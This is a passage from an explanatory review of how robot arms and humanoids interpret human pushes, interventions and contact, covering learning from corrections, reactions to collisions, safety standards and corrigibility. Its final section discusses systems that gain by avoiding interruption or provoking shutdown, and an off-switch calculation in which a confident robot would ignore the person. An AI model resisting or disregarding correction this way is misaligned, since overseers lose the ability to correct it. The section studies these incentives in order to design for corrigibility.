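The main danger is that the robot also ignores corrections it could have learned from. Someone sitting to one side of the arm may have to push at an angle. A 15-newton push at 45 degrees from vertical gives a β̂ about 17 times lower than the same push at 10 degrees, and only about twice as high as the nearly sideways push. The person wants the mug lower in both the 10-degree and 45-degree cases, but the robot may treat the 45-degree push as one it can't explain.

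Pushing harder makes this worse. By the same formula, doubling the force at a given angle quadruples the wasted effort and reduces β̂ to a quarter of its value. A person whose gentle push the robot ignores will probably push harder, and the robot may then learn less from them.

People may also understand a feature differently from the designers. Bobu and colleagues' height feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every waypoint, so the ideal path dropped straight to the table and stayed just above it. Most participants lowered the cup gradually, which looked like a poor attempt by that measure. The robot often couldn't identify height as the feature that mattered from one demonstration, but it could from all 12 together. When β̂ is low, the robot can't tell whether a feature is missing or the person doesn't behave as the exponential model assumes.

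The robot can also make the opposite mistake, when a feature it already knows happens to fit a correction the person made for another reason. When participants started from a different position and kept the cup away from their bodies, some of their paths also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. This problem grows as designers add features, because with enough of them some combination will fit almost any push. The remedy is more varied feedback, which a single wrong objective is less likely to fit.

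On this evidence, learning less from a single puzzling push is a reasonable default, because the person can push again, while learning the wrong thing may alter a weight that was already correct. But it is a poor response to the fifth push in the same direction. The study found that learning less did no measurable harm when the robot had the right feature, but the participants were mostly technical people who had just seen the path they were supposed to teach. It could do more harm to the results of people who push from awkward positions.

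How the robot responds to a low β̂ matters as much as the estimate. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while an assistive robot might dismiss the correction and carry on. Asking seems better whenever the person is available to answer, because they can say what the robot is missing. A robot can also let the push move its arm without changing its weights.

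### Learning the missing feature

When a robot detects that a feature may be missing, it can try to learn that feature. Mehta and Losey describe a method called FERL, in which the person gives separate demonstrations of the missing feature before teaching the task. For tilt, the person might move the mug from lying on its side to standing upright, so that the robot can learn to measure how upright the mug is. The robot then learns a weight for the new feature in the usual way.

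Their own method skips this step by learning a reward directly from the state of the arm and the objects around it. They compared it with FERL and with Coactive, a method that assumes the robot already has every relevant feature. Ten simulated people taught a real UR10 arm with one demonstration and 19 corrections. FERL also received ten demonstrations of each missing feature.

| Features the robot had | Keeping near the table | Avoiding the laptop | Keeping the cup upright |
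|---|---|---|---|
| All | Similar to both rivals | Similar to Coactive, worse than FERL | Worse than both |
| One missing | Similar to Coactive, better than FERL | Better than both | Better than both |
| None | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

A list of features therefore helps a robot if it is complete, but otherwise hinders it. A robot in a home can't know in advance whether its list is complete, which is an argument for keeping the list but checking whether it explains what people do. The learned reward is a neural network, and people can't easily tell by inspecting it whether it has learned about tilt or about something that usually accompanies tilt.

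In a more recent approach, the robot asks the person for the missing evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that looks for features a person's demonstrations have left unclear, perhaps because those features were hard to demonstrate or never came up. The robot explains in ordinary language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulated tabletop tasks and a user study with a Franka arm, the robot recovered the right objective better with these targeted requests than with random requests or passively collected demonstrations.

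Merker and colleagues use demonstrations instead of pushes, but a robot could ask a similar question after a push it can't explain. If it has a tilt feature but little evidence about it, it could ask the person to show how level the mug should be. If it can't measure tilt, it can't ask about it, and the person would first have to show it what "upright" means, as in FERL.

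## What does the moment of intervening, or not intervening, reveal?

People leave a robot arm alone for most of a movement, and the robot can learn from that as well as from a push. Suppose the arm carries a mug 40 centimetres above the table, then drifts up to 50, and the person presses it down. The press shows that they want the mug lower, and its timing suggests that they could tolerate 40 centimetres but not 50.

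How much a robot can learn from not being pushed depends on why the person didn't push. Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability that the person minds how high it carries a mug. Someone who minds would push during 80% of trips, and someone who doesn't would push during 5%. After a trip without a push, the probability that the person minds falls to 17%. If the person spends half of all trips looking at their phone and never pushes during those trips, both rates halve, and the probability falls only to 38%.

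### Silence as approval

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, built a learning method on the idea that a supervisor who doesn't step in is content with what the robot is doing. They gave a longer account in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). A person watches a small self-driving car and takes over the steering when necessary. The car learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, under three rules:

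Q(s, a) ≤ B for what the car did while the person left it alone

Q(s, a) > B for what the car did just before the person took over

Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for the person's own action a, compared with any alternative a′

B is the threshold between good enough and bad. Under the first rule, not intervening shows only that the cost was below B. Someone who wants the mug at 10 centimetres but tolerates anything up to 45 would not intervene at either 12 or 44.

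A rival method, HG-DAgger, learns only from the person's own driving, so it can learn to recover from a skid without learning to avoid one. In the test on a real car, which had to take a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger stopped colliding with things after 560 samples of driving, while Spencer and colleagues' method needed 1,120. But by the end of training, HG-DAgger still weaved, and its steering was about 60% jerkier. Learning from when the person did not intervene therefore made the real car drive more smoothly but did not make it safe sooner.

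The method assumes that the person steps in as soon as the car's behaviour stops being good enough, and no earlier. Spencer and colleagues told their driver to be as consistent as possible. They chose to label the last 15 steps before a takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. In a simulation where the supervisor judged similar situations inconsistently, the car's performance levelled off below what it should have reached. In another, learning was slower when the supervisor stepped in too readily or too rarely.

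### Whether stepping in is worth the effort

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in. In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to intervene if they expect the robot to hit the jar, and if the jar is made of glass and not plastic. The probability that they intervene is

P(intervene) = Θ(Q_own − Q_robot − c)

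Q_own is the value of what the person would do, Q_robot is the average value of what they expect the robot to do, and c is the cost of intervening. Here a higher Q is better, and Θ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the person's own action is worth 3, they expect the robot's to be worth 1, and c is 1. They step in 84% of the time. If the arm is hard to reach and c is 3, they step in 16% of the time. If c is 1 but they trust the robot to recover, and so expect its action to be worth 2.5, they step in 31% of the time. These rates differ even though the person wants the same thing in all three cases.

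Because the decision to step in depends only on the difference between gain and cost, it doesn't show whether a preference is mild or strong. A person who would gain 2 at a cost of 1 intervenes as often as one who would gain 4 at a cost of 3. Korkmaz and Bıyık also train on what people do after stepping in, which gives further evidence. But they set the cost c by hand for each task, so the robot doesn't learn how reluctant a particular person is.

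The robot trains two neural networks together, one for its own policy and one for what the person expects it to do. After four rounds of training with three attempts each, a real arm that had been unable to fit a block through a matching hole succeeded 80% of the time. In a study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than both an ordinary neural network and always guessing that nobody would step in. The participants took over with a game controller and never touched the arm.

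Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model considers only the current moment, so it can't represent someone who lets the robot make a recoverable mistake before taking over. The model also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do. Their participants had watched three of the robot's attempts beforehand, which a visitor to someone's kitchen would not have done.

### Other reasons to hold back

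The cost c could include more than effort. Some people are afraid to put a hand near a moving arm, and a guest may think it rude to interfere with someone else's robot. Korkmaz and Bıyık did not measure fear or politeness. If either kept a person from intervening, a robot that treats inaction as approval would infer that the person was satisfied.

When a person isn't watching a robot, their not intervening doesn't reflect a judgement about what it is doing. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) uses a supervisor's trust in the robot and engagement in a second task to predict when they will intervene. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) argues that people who trust a robot are less likely to watch it, and less likely to stop it when they do see something unexpected. A robot should therefore learn less from a lack of intervention when the person trusts it.

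People also weigh what could go wrong. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people clear a table with a robot that was fully capable of the job. Inexperienced participants still stopped it from moving a wine glass. In the online version, the team scored 3 points if the robot moved the glass safely, lost 9 if it failed, and scored nothing if the person stepped in. To maximise the score, a person should leave the glass to the robot only if they think it has more than a 75% chance of succeeding. The team lost no points if the robot dropped a plastic bottle, so a person should leave the bottles to it however clumsy they think it is, and doing so is no evidence that they trust it.

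People intervened significantly less often when the robot planned around their trust, moving the bottles first and the glass later, than when it started with the glass. The robot's skill and the value of the glass were the same in both cases. A fall in interventions may therefore come from a change in people's trust rather than an improvement in the robot's behaviour.

Experience with robots also affects when people intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels and to help it once in each of four scenarios. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to free itself. An early intervention may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the robot as much as a strong preference. It may also reflect the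 difficulty of the task. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), people tend to take over where the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck and to hand back control once it is through.

### The seconds before a correction

Wang and Fitzgerald also used their 876 physical corrections to study how a person's opinion of the robot changes before they intervene. A Kinova arm carried shapes to holes of matching colours, and people moved its gripper by hand to correct it, with an admittance controller letting the arm follow.

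*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) draws on a dataset of 3,585 corrections but uses only those from the first 90% of the planned motion, so that there is enough movement to compare before and after the intervention. About three quarters of the corrections came in the last tenth, when the shape had almost reached its destination. A robot that treated the lack of a correction as approval would have counted nearly the whole motion as good enough, even in trials where it was heading for the wrong hole.

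Wang and Fitzgerald tested two hypotheses about the period before an intervention. In the first, the value that the person sees in the robot's behaviour declines steadily until they step in:

V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) for every moment t before the intervention

Under the second hypothesis, the value rises while the robot seems to be making progress and then drops. A mug that drifts steadily upwards fits the first hypothesis, and one that approaches the right spot and then overshoots fits the second. The researchers compared both hypotheses with two models that learned from what happened after the intervention, assuming that people preferred the corrected movement to the one the robot had planned. One compared the two movements as wholes, and the other compared them at 30 matching points.

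They judged each model by how well it located the right hole and predicted the time left before the person intervened. The figures below come from the runs they used to choose their settings.

| What the model learned from | Error in locating the goal | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned movements, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Corrected and planned movements, as wholes | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
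| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Peak and drop before the intervention | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The goal error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's map of likely goals is from a target map centred on the right hole with a spread of three centimetres. It is zero when the two maps match exactly. If the model's map had the right spread and only its centre were wrong, a goal error of 0.073 would mean the centre was off by 1.1 centimetres, 0.159 by 1.7, and 0.703 by 3.6.

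Comparing the movements point by point located the goal best, which isn't surprising, because people usually let go of the gripper very close to the right hole. The steady-decline model did nearly as well, which is more surprising because it used only what happened before anyone touched the arm. The robot's own path may have helped, since half of its planned failures ended near the correct hole. The researchers also used the true goals to train the model, so it learned values that point to the goal and may not match how people judged the robot from moment to moment.

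An error of under a second is small for corrections that typically come about 14 seconds into the motion. But Wang and Fitzgerald gave the models the correct goal and tested them only on trials in which someone intervened, so the models predicted how soon a person would intervene, not whether they would. The point-by-point model never learned from the period before the intervention, yet its error was only a quarter of a second larger. Shuffling the order of the values made the steady-decline model's predictions significantly worse, so the order contains information. Still, much of the accuracy may come from simpler regularities, such as how long the motions usually last. The researchers didn't compare their models with a prediction based on elapsed time alone.

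The steady-decline model did better than the peak-and-drop model on both measures. But the peak-and-drop model also had to estimate when each peak occurred, which makes it harder to fit, so its larger errors don't show that people's opinions never rise before they fall. A model that combined steady decline with the point-by-point comparison did well at both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

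Timing seems most useful just after someone takes hold of the arm. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, adding the time of the intervention to the position and initial direction of the gripper improved the estimate of the goal when the analysis left out corrections in the last tenth of the motion, but made it worse when the analysis included them. Timing added nothing once the estimate included where the person had let go.

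### The same wish, a different robot

Participants always had to get each shape into the right hole, but when they intervened depended on which robot they were supervising. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the first analysis of this experiment, which had 60 participants. Half supervised a competent robot that would have put 75% of the shapes in the right hole without help, and half a poor one that would have managed 25%. The robot's motion was predictable (short and efficient), legible (exaggerated so that an observer could guess the goal early) or illegible (heading for the wrong goals first). Each person supervised 64 trials with one kind of robot.

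| Measure | Poor robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time before a correction, predictable motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Time before a correction, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Path remaining at the correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Planned failures that people left uncorrected | 11.3% | 2.8% |

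People corrected the competent robot earlier than the poor one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it more and correct it later. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and react to the first sign of trouble, while they give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

Part of the difference may come from unnecessary corrections. By the table's rates, they made up about a quarter of all corrections to the competent robot and less than 1% of those to the poor one. Unnecessary corrections probably tend to come early, because someone who waits can see that the robot is about to succeed.

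The last row of the table also conflicts with the paper's other figures. The 30 people with the poor robot saw 1,440 planned failures and made 1,411 first corrections. If they had missed 11.3% of the failures, they would have corrected about 1,280 of them, and to make the remaining corrections they would have had to correct more than a quarter of the planned successes, not 2%. A miss rate of 2.8% fits almost exactly. The number of corrections to the competent robot also fits better if the two rates are swapped. If the paper reversed them, people missed more of the competent robot's mistakes, as the researchers originally predicted and as Chen and colleagues' results on trust would suggest.

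Legible motion did not significantly change how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary. The amount of torque people applied over a correction was only weakly correlated with how precisely they placed the shape, with correlations ranging from 0.01 to 0.18 across the six kinds of robot. For the poor robot, the correlation was significantly weaker with legible motion than with predictable motion.

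If someone with the same preference steps in at different points on different robots, designers can't safely reuse one robot's intervention threshold on another. Suppose someone wants the mug 10 centimetres above the table. They let a clumsy arm reach 50 centimetres before stepping in, but would correct a better arm at 30. If the better arm learns from the clumsy one's records, it will treat 40 centimetres as acceptable, and its owner will have to keep pushing it down. The position where the person leaves the mug should transfer better, because they would bring it down to 10 centimetres with either arm.

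For the same reason, the number of corrections is a poor measure of progress. As a robot improves, its owner may start correcting faults they used to overlook.

### After a push that changed nothing

People find out whether a robot has learned from a correction by watching what it does next. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that when a robot updates its behaviour in batches, the person may not be able to tell which correction it learned from. A push can therefore seem to have no effect even though the robot has stored it for later.

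The evidence on what people do next is indirect. Bajcsy and colleagues' participants pushed harder and for longer on the arm that never learned, but the experimenters had told them to get it onto the desired path. Wang and colleagues' robot never learned either, although the participants believed it did. They didn't give up over 64 trials, and they missed fewer necessary corrections in the second half than in the first. But even though their pushes taught the robot nothing, each one moved the arm where they guided it, and they expected a bonus for every success.

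Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula suggests that people would eventually stop. If a push has only a probability q of changing anything, the expected gain shrinks in proportion:

P(intervene) = Θ(q(Q_own − Q_robot) − c)

With a gain of 3 from a successful push and a loss of 1 from any push, a person who is sure the push will work steps in 98% of the time. That falls to 50% if they think it has a one in three chance of working, and to 16% if they think it has none. However, someone who thinks the robot didn't feel the first push has a reason to press harder. The same person might press harder on the second attempt and give up by the tenth. Researchers could test this with a robot arm that starts responding only after a person's first few pushes, and record how hard and how often the person pushes over several days.

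If a robot ignores a push, the person may push harder or give up, and either reaction could mislead the robot. A contact classifier may mistake a harder, sharper push for a collision. If the person gives up, a robot that follows Spencer and colleagues' first rule will label the behaviour the person objected to as good enough. To avoid this, the robot could record whether it acted on the last push and, if it didn't, not count the person's inaction as approval.

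## What should a robot do in the first instant, before it knows what the contact meant?

A robot has to react to a contact before it can work out what the contact meant. Zhang and colleagues' classifier took about 200 milliseconds to label a contact reliably, and an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 10 centimetres in that time.

In Haddadin and colleagues' survey, the robot detects and classifies a contact, reacts to it, and then decides whether to resume its task. They recommend building the reaction into the lowest level of control, where it can act fastest. The reactions they list include stopping, slowing down, retracting and making the arm less stiff. Stopping is the simplest, but they warn that a stopped robot may block or constrain the person.

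The robot's reaction usually comes too late to soften the first blow. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008), in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, drove a lightweight arm at 0.4 metres per second into a test rig that imitated a human arm. The force peaked within 25 milliseconds, and none of the reactions they tried reduced the peak. The robot can still affect what happens next, which often matters more. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, points out that most real injuries, and especially deaths, come from the robot continuing to press on the body after the first impact.

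### Five reactions

After detecting a contact, an arm can stop and hold its position. It can go limp, with its motors supporting only its own weight. It can also back away by a set distance, follow the force for as long as someone pushes, or carry on. The table draws mainly on Vorndamme and colleagues' analysis.

| Reaction | Contact it suits | Whom it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold | A collision with someone who is free to move away | Someone trapped between the arm and a solid surface |
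| Go limp | A trapped person | Anyone near a spilled load or in the way of the drifting arm |
| Back away | A collision with clear space behind the arm | Anyone standing in that space |
| Follow the force | Deliberate guiding | Anyone the arm reaches after an accidental lean |
| Carry on | A false alarm or a light brush | Anyone the arm is pressing on |

In the 2008 tests, contact ended quickly whether the robot stopped or moved away from the force. When the arm went limp instead, it kept drifting into the rig and pressed on it a second time, though gently, and the force took up to 400 milliseconds to reach zero. The researchers recommended moving away first and then going limp.

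They also ran the arm into the chest of a person who could not see it coming. At 0.7 metres per second, stopping and going limp worked about equally well. Both kept the force below about 75 newtons and ended the contact within a tenth of a second. But the person was standing free and could be knocked away from the arm, so this test could not reveal the main danger of stopping.

Haddadin and colleagues also developed a gentler response for light contact, in which a push against the arm's motion slows the arm along its planned path. The speed is multiplied by

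½(1 + cos πΨ)

where Ψ is the strength of the push as a share of the push needed to stop the arm. If the designers choose 15 newtons as the stopping force, a push of 7.5 newtons halves the speed. With the researchers' example settings, the arm then stays still until the push reaches 22.5 newtons, and above that it moves back the way it came. If the force passes a separate, higher limit, the arm goes limp.

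This scheme uses the strength of a contact to tell cooperation from collisions. That is unreliable, but some of its mistakes do little harm. If a parent shoves the arm away from a child's hand, the robot may treat the shove as a collision and go limp, which lets the parent move the arm easily, as they wanted. The scheme handles sideways pushes worse, because the slowing rule responds only to force against the motion. If someone gently pushes the mug sideways, away from a laptop, the robot doesn't respond.

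### A trapped hand

Suppose the arm lowers the mug and pins the person's hand against the table. They push upwards, slowly and steadily, just as they would if they wanted the mug carried higher. A robot that has only joint torque data may not be able to distinguish a trapped hand from a correction.

If the arm stops and holds, the hand stays trapped. The more stiffly the arm holds its position, the harder the person has to push to get free. Lifting the arm by two centimetres takes 6 newtons at a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, and 100 newtons at 5,000 newtons per metre. If the arm has locked its brakes, the person may not be able to move it at all.

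Both of these people need the arm to go up, so the robot can help either one by going limp or following the force, without first telling them apart. Vorndamme and colleagues also recommend going limp when the person can't move away. They count a contact as clamping if it pins part of the body for more than half a second, so the robot has little time to decide.

Following the force works less well when the robot's own links trap someone, as when a finger is caught in a closing elbow joint. The links press on the finger from both sides, so the direction of the overall force may not show which way to open the gap. *SafePR* (Mohammad, Habich and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem on a parallel robot, in which several motor-driven legs move one platform. A neural network used the estimated force to decide whether the robot had hit something or clamped it between the two links of a leg. The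 robot then retracted the part that was hit if there had been a collision, or opened the leg if there had been a clamping.

The network correctly identified 80% of clampings and 85% of collisions in postures that were not in its training data. About one clamping in five would therefore trigger the wrong reaction, which may leave the object partly clamped. In an earlier test, the robot responded to a clamping by moving its platform away along the line of the force, and it released the object only partly.

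Mohammad and colleagues then tested the complete system in 72 trials, with the platform moving at up to 1.5 metres per second. The system ended every collision within 125 milliseconds and every clamping within about 300. But in one clamping trial they describe in detail, the force fell almost to zero after a tenth of a second and then rose again. They acknowledge that a person might not have got free in that time.

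The robot also had a fallback in case the network was wrong. If the force rose past a second, higher threshold, the robot went limp, on the assumption that its reaction was making things worse. Other robots could use the same precaution, since it doesn't depend on knowing what the contact was. If the force increases as an arm backs away, the arm has probably moved the wrong way.

The trials don't show how the system would treat a person. The robot hit or clamped a pylon fixed to its base, but a person can push back, pull free or change their mind. The network also has only two labels for a contact, so if someone took hold of the platform to guide it, the system would have to treat that as a collision or a clamping.

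### Weighing the mistakes

When different contacts call for different reactions, the robot can compare how bad each mistake would be. Suppose it can either stop or yield to the force, and the probability that the contact was accidental is p. Stopping when the person was correcting the robot has a penalty of 1, because they have to push again. Yielding when they bumped it by accident has a penalty of 50, because the arm may swing hot coffee into someone. The right reaction has no penalty. These figures are invented for illustration.

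The expected cost of stopping is 1 − p, and the expected cost of yielding is 50p. The robot should yield only if

50p < 1 − p

which means that p has to be below 1/51, or about 2%. That is a demanding standard. At the error rates Lippi and colleagues found with new users, about 4% of the contacts labelled deliberate would be accidents even if only one contact in ten was accidental. A robot with these costs would stop every time anyone pushed it, however good their reasons.

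The calculation assumes that stopping is harmless, which is false if the arm has trapped someone. Suppose that holding a trapped person costs 500 and yielding to them costs nothing. Let t be the probability that someone is trapped, and b the probability that the contact was a harmless bump. The robot should now yield if

50b < (1 − b − t) + 500t

| Chance that someone is trapped | Yield if the chance of a harmless bump is below |
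|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | Any value |

So a small chance of trapping someone can reverse the decision. The robot can estimate that chance partly from its surroundings, since an arm descending towards a table could trap a hand but one in open space has nothing to trap it against. The same push could justify stopping at the top of the mug's path and yielding near the bottom. Designers can also lower the chance in advance, for example with barriers that keep people out of places where the arm could pin them.

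The robot can also yield only a limited distance. Two of the ten reactions that Vorndamme and colleagues selected for testing let the arm move freely for two centimetres and then stop it. They chose that distance to give the person room to get away comfortably and make a second collision unlikely. If the limit reduced the penalty for yielding to a bump from 50 to 5, the robot could yield whenever the chance of a bump was below 1/6, even with no risk of trapping.

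Another of their reactions lets the arm move freely but keeps its hand at a fixed angle, so that an open container stays upright. For the coffee arm, combining the two seems a sensible default. The arm would give way for a couple of centimetres with the mug level, then hold while the robot works out what the person wants. A person's trapped hand could get out, and a bump from an elbow would not move the mug far. Someone making a correction would feel the arm start to move, but would have to keep pushing for a moment before it went further. If a person's hand was still trapped after two centimetres, the arm would have to keep yielding.

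What the robot does after its first reaction needs just as much care. In Vorndamme and colleagues' system, a robot that has gone limp waits for a touch or a timeout, then retraces its movement to the point of collision and resumes its task. Retracing is cautious after an accident, because the arm has just passed through that space safely. But after a correction, the robot would be carrying the mug back to the place the person pushed it away from. A robot that is unsure whether it has been bumped or corrected shouldn't resume its old path just because time has run out.

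### Robots that can fall over

An arm bolted to a table can stop or go limp without falling, but a humanoid has to keep its leg motors running to stay upright. Cutting the power to all its motors may bring it down on the person the stop was supposed to protect. Locking every joint is also risky because the robot then can't shift its weight or take a step.

Even a moderate push can threaten a humanoid robot's balance. If the robot weighs 35 kilograms and its weight rests 10 centimetres behind the front edge of its feet, gravity resists tipping with about 34 newton-metres of torque. A steady push of 15 newtons on its back, one metre above the floor, produces 15 newton-metres, so the robot can stand still. A push of 35 newtons at the same height would tip it forwards unless it leaned back or took a step.

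Cardona and colleagues describe staying balanced while giving way to a push as a significant challenge for humanoids. Some controllers rank goals strictly, with balance and secure footing above interaction with the person, so the robot gives way only as far as its balance allows. Others weight the goals against each other. This allows smoother compromises, but a badly chosen weight could let a push take priority over staying upright. For these controllers, Cardona and colleagues advise making critical safety requirements strict limits.

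A strict ranking seems right when a fall could injure someone, but it makes the robot harder for people to understand. If someone pushes a humanoid away from a child, it may push back or step sideways to keep its balance, which could look to them like a refusal to move. The robot might also step onto another person's foot.

The robot can often give way with only part of its body. If someone pushes its forearm, the arm could go limp while the legs keep the robot balanced, compensating as the arm's weight shifts. The robot also has to know where the contact is and how strong it is. Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin (2017), in *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids*, stress that a humanoid needs accurate information like this to stay stable as it reacts.

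The possibility of a fall also changes the earlier calculation. Suppose that stopping makes the robot fall one time in ten and that a fall carries a penalty of 100. Stopping then adds an average penalty of 10, whatever the contact meant. If yielding keeps the robot balanced, it should yield whenever the chance that the contact was accidental is below 11/51, or about 22%, compared with 2% for the arm on the table.

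### What the safety standards require

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its current edition, published in February 2025, has one part on robots and another on the applications and work cells that use them. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee, the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them can therefore presume that it meets the Machinery Directive's safety requirements that they cover. The United States has adopted the same material as R15.06-2025, which replaces the word "cobot" with "collaborative application", according to Van der Hoeven's *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (2025).

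Rules for robots that work beside people were once in a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. Their content is now in Part 2 of ISO 10218, but the older document is still in circulation. ISO (2025) still describes it as a complement to Part 2, and ANSI's *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2* package includes all three documents.

Part 2 sets limits on force and pressure for two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot has clamped a body part that the person can't pull free. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to move. For the hand and arm, Mohammad and colleagues cite ISO/TS 15066 limits of 140 to 160 newtons for quasi-static contact and 280 to 320 newtons for transient contact. Their robot stayed within these limits in all 72 trials.

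These limits are meant to protect people from injury, and are far above the forces people use to correct a robot. Someone who wants the mug lower may push with 15 newtons, about a tenth of the quasi-static limit for the hand. A robot arm could press back with 100 newtons and still comply with the force limit, as long as the contact pressure was also low enough.

The safety functions that IBF Solutions lists concern stopping and speed. Robots must have an emergency stop, a protective stop and a reduced-speed function that limits them to 25 centimetres per second. None of these requires the robot to recognise what a person intended. Hand-guided control, one of the three types of collaboration in Part 2, comes closest, but the person has chosen to steer the robot, so it doesn't have to infer that the contact is deliberate.

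IBF Solutions covers only some of the changes in the standard, whose second part alone runs to more than 200 pages, so the standard may contain a requirement about intent that IBF Solutions doesn't mention. But research on the previous edition suggests the same division of labour. Vorndamme and colleagues describe stopping as the only standardised reaction to a collision. Their own framework uses the person's intent to choose a reaction, but it assumes that the designers know the intent in advance or that another part of the system has already identified it correctly. A robot that stops whenever someone tries to correct it could satisfy every requirement described here.

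The coffee arm falls outside these rules if it works in someone's kitchen, because ISO excludes consumer products from Part 2, along with healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. Part 2 also doesn't cover the hazards of a mobile platform moving around with a robot arm mounted on it. For industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, which was still in development in 2025. ISO 10218 defines an emergency stop as ending all hazardous machine functions, and a standard for humanoids will have to specify whether the motors that hold the robot up should keep running after an emergency stop.

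## Should a corrigible robot ever disregard a push?

Once a robot has stopped or given way, it still has to decide whether to act on the push or treat it as a mistake and go back to its plan. The decision matters most when the plan is wrong, because the push may be the robot's only evidence of the error.

A corrigible system accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, without resisting or working around them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four requirements. The system should tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report them. And it should preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds. Nayebi (2026) explains that this goal is appealing because designers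 don't have to specify everything people value, only keep the system open to correction when it goes wrong. Much of this research imagines a shutdown button, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers any request to shut down, which could include a hand pressing on a robot's arm.

### How a goal can work against correction

Soares and colleagues observe that a system built to maximise a score usually scores higher if nobody interrupts it. If the coffee robot gets 10 points for delivering the mug and 4 for letting someone stop it, it gains by carrying the mug where nobody can reach the arm. If being stopped is instead worth 15 points, it gains by provoking people into stopping it, for example by tilting the mug. In the simple model that Soares and colleagues analyse, both incentives disappear only when the two outcomes are worth the same. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops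 the requirement that a system never encourage its own shutdown, since doing so may be right when carrying on would be catastrophic.

None of the robot arms described so far tries to avoid people's hands. According to Soares and colleagues, a simple system is easy to shut down on request, and the difficulty begins when a system can consider ways around the request. The method of Losey and colleagues already gives a robot a mild incentive to avoid being pushed. Its reward includes a penalty for the person's effort, so the robot could in principle score higher by staying out of reach. The robot doesn't do this, because it plans as though nobody will push it. A more capable planner that predicted pushes would not have this protection.

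### What an unsure robot gains from being stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot does better by leaving its off switch enabled. The robot aims to do what is valuable to a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it.

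Suppose the planned path for the mug is worth 10 if the person is happy with it and −10 if they aren't, and stopping is worth 0. If the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the plan is wrong, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4 on average. If it waits, and the person stops every wrong plan and no right ones, the average is 0.7 × 10, or 7. The robot gains 3 by waiting because the person prevents each loss of 10. The gain is 10 times the chance that the plan is wrong (as long as that chance is below half), so it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain that the plan is right.

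Real people are less reliable. Suppose they push the arm in 80% of cases where the plan is wrong, and bump it by accident in 4% of cases where the plan is right. If w is the chance that the plan is wrong, and the robot stops at every push, the gain from waiting is

10 × [0.8w − 0.04(1 − w)]

| Chance that the plan is wrong | Value of acting at once | Gain from waiting, perfect person | Gain from waiting, fallible person |
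|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 3 | 2.12 |
| 5% | 9 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 9.9 | 0.05 | −0.36 |

In the last row, the robot expects to lose more from interrupted good trips than it saves on bad ones, so by its own estimate it should ignore the person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

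gain = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

P(C) is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to let the plan go ahead as its value rises. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's judgement, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the person's decisions had nothing to do with the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use lightning as an example of a random event that switches a robot off. An elbow accidentally knocking the robot's arm is similar, since it is no more likely to happen when the plan is bad.

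*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, when people reason imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty about what they want. It warns against learning methods that ignore uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that too much uncertainty makes a robot useless, because it can no longer tell which plan is worth proposing.

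### The same push on two robots

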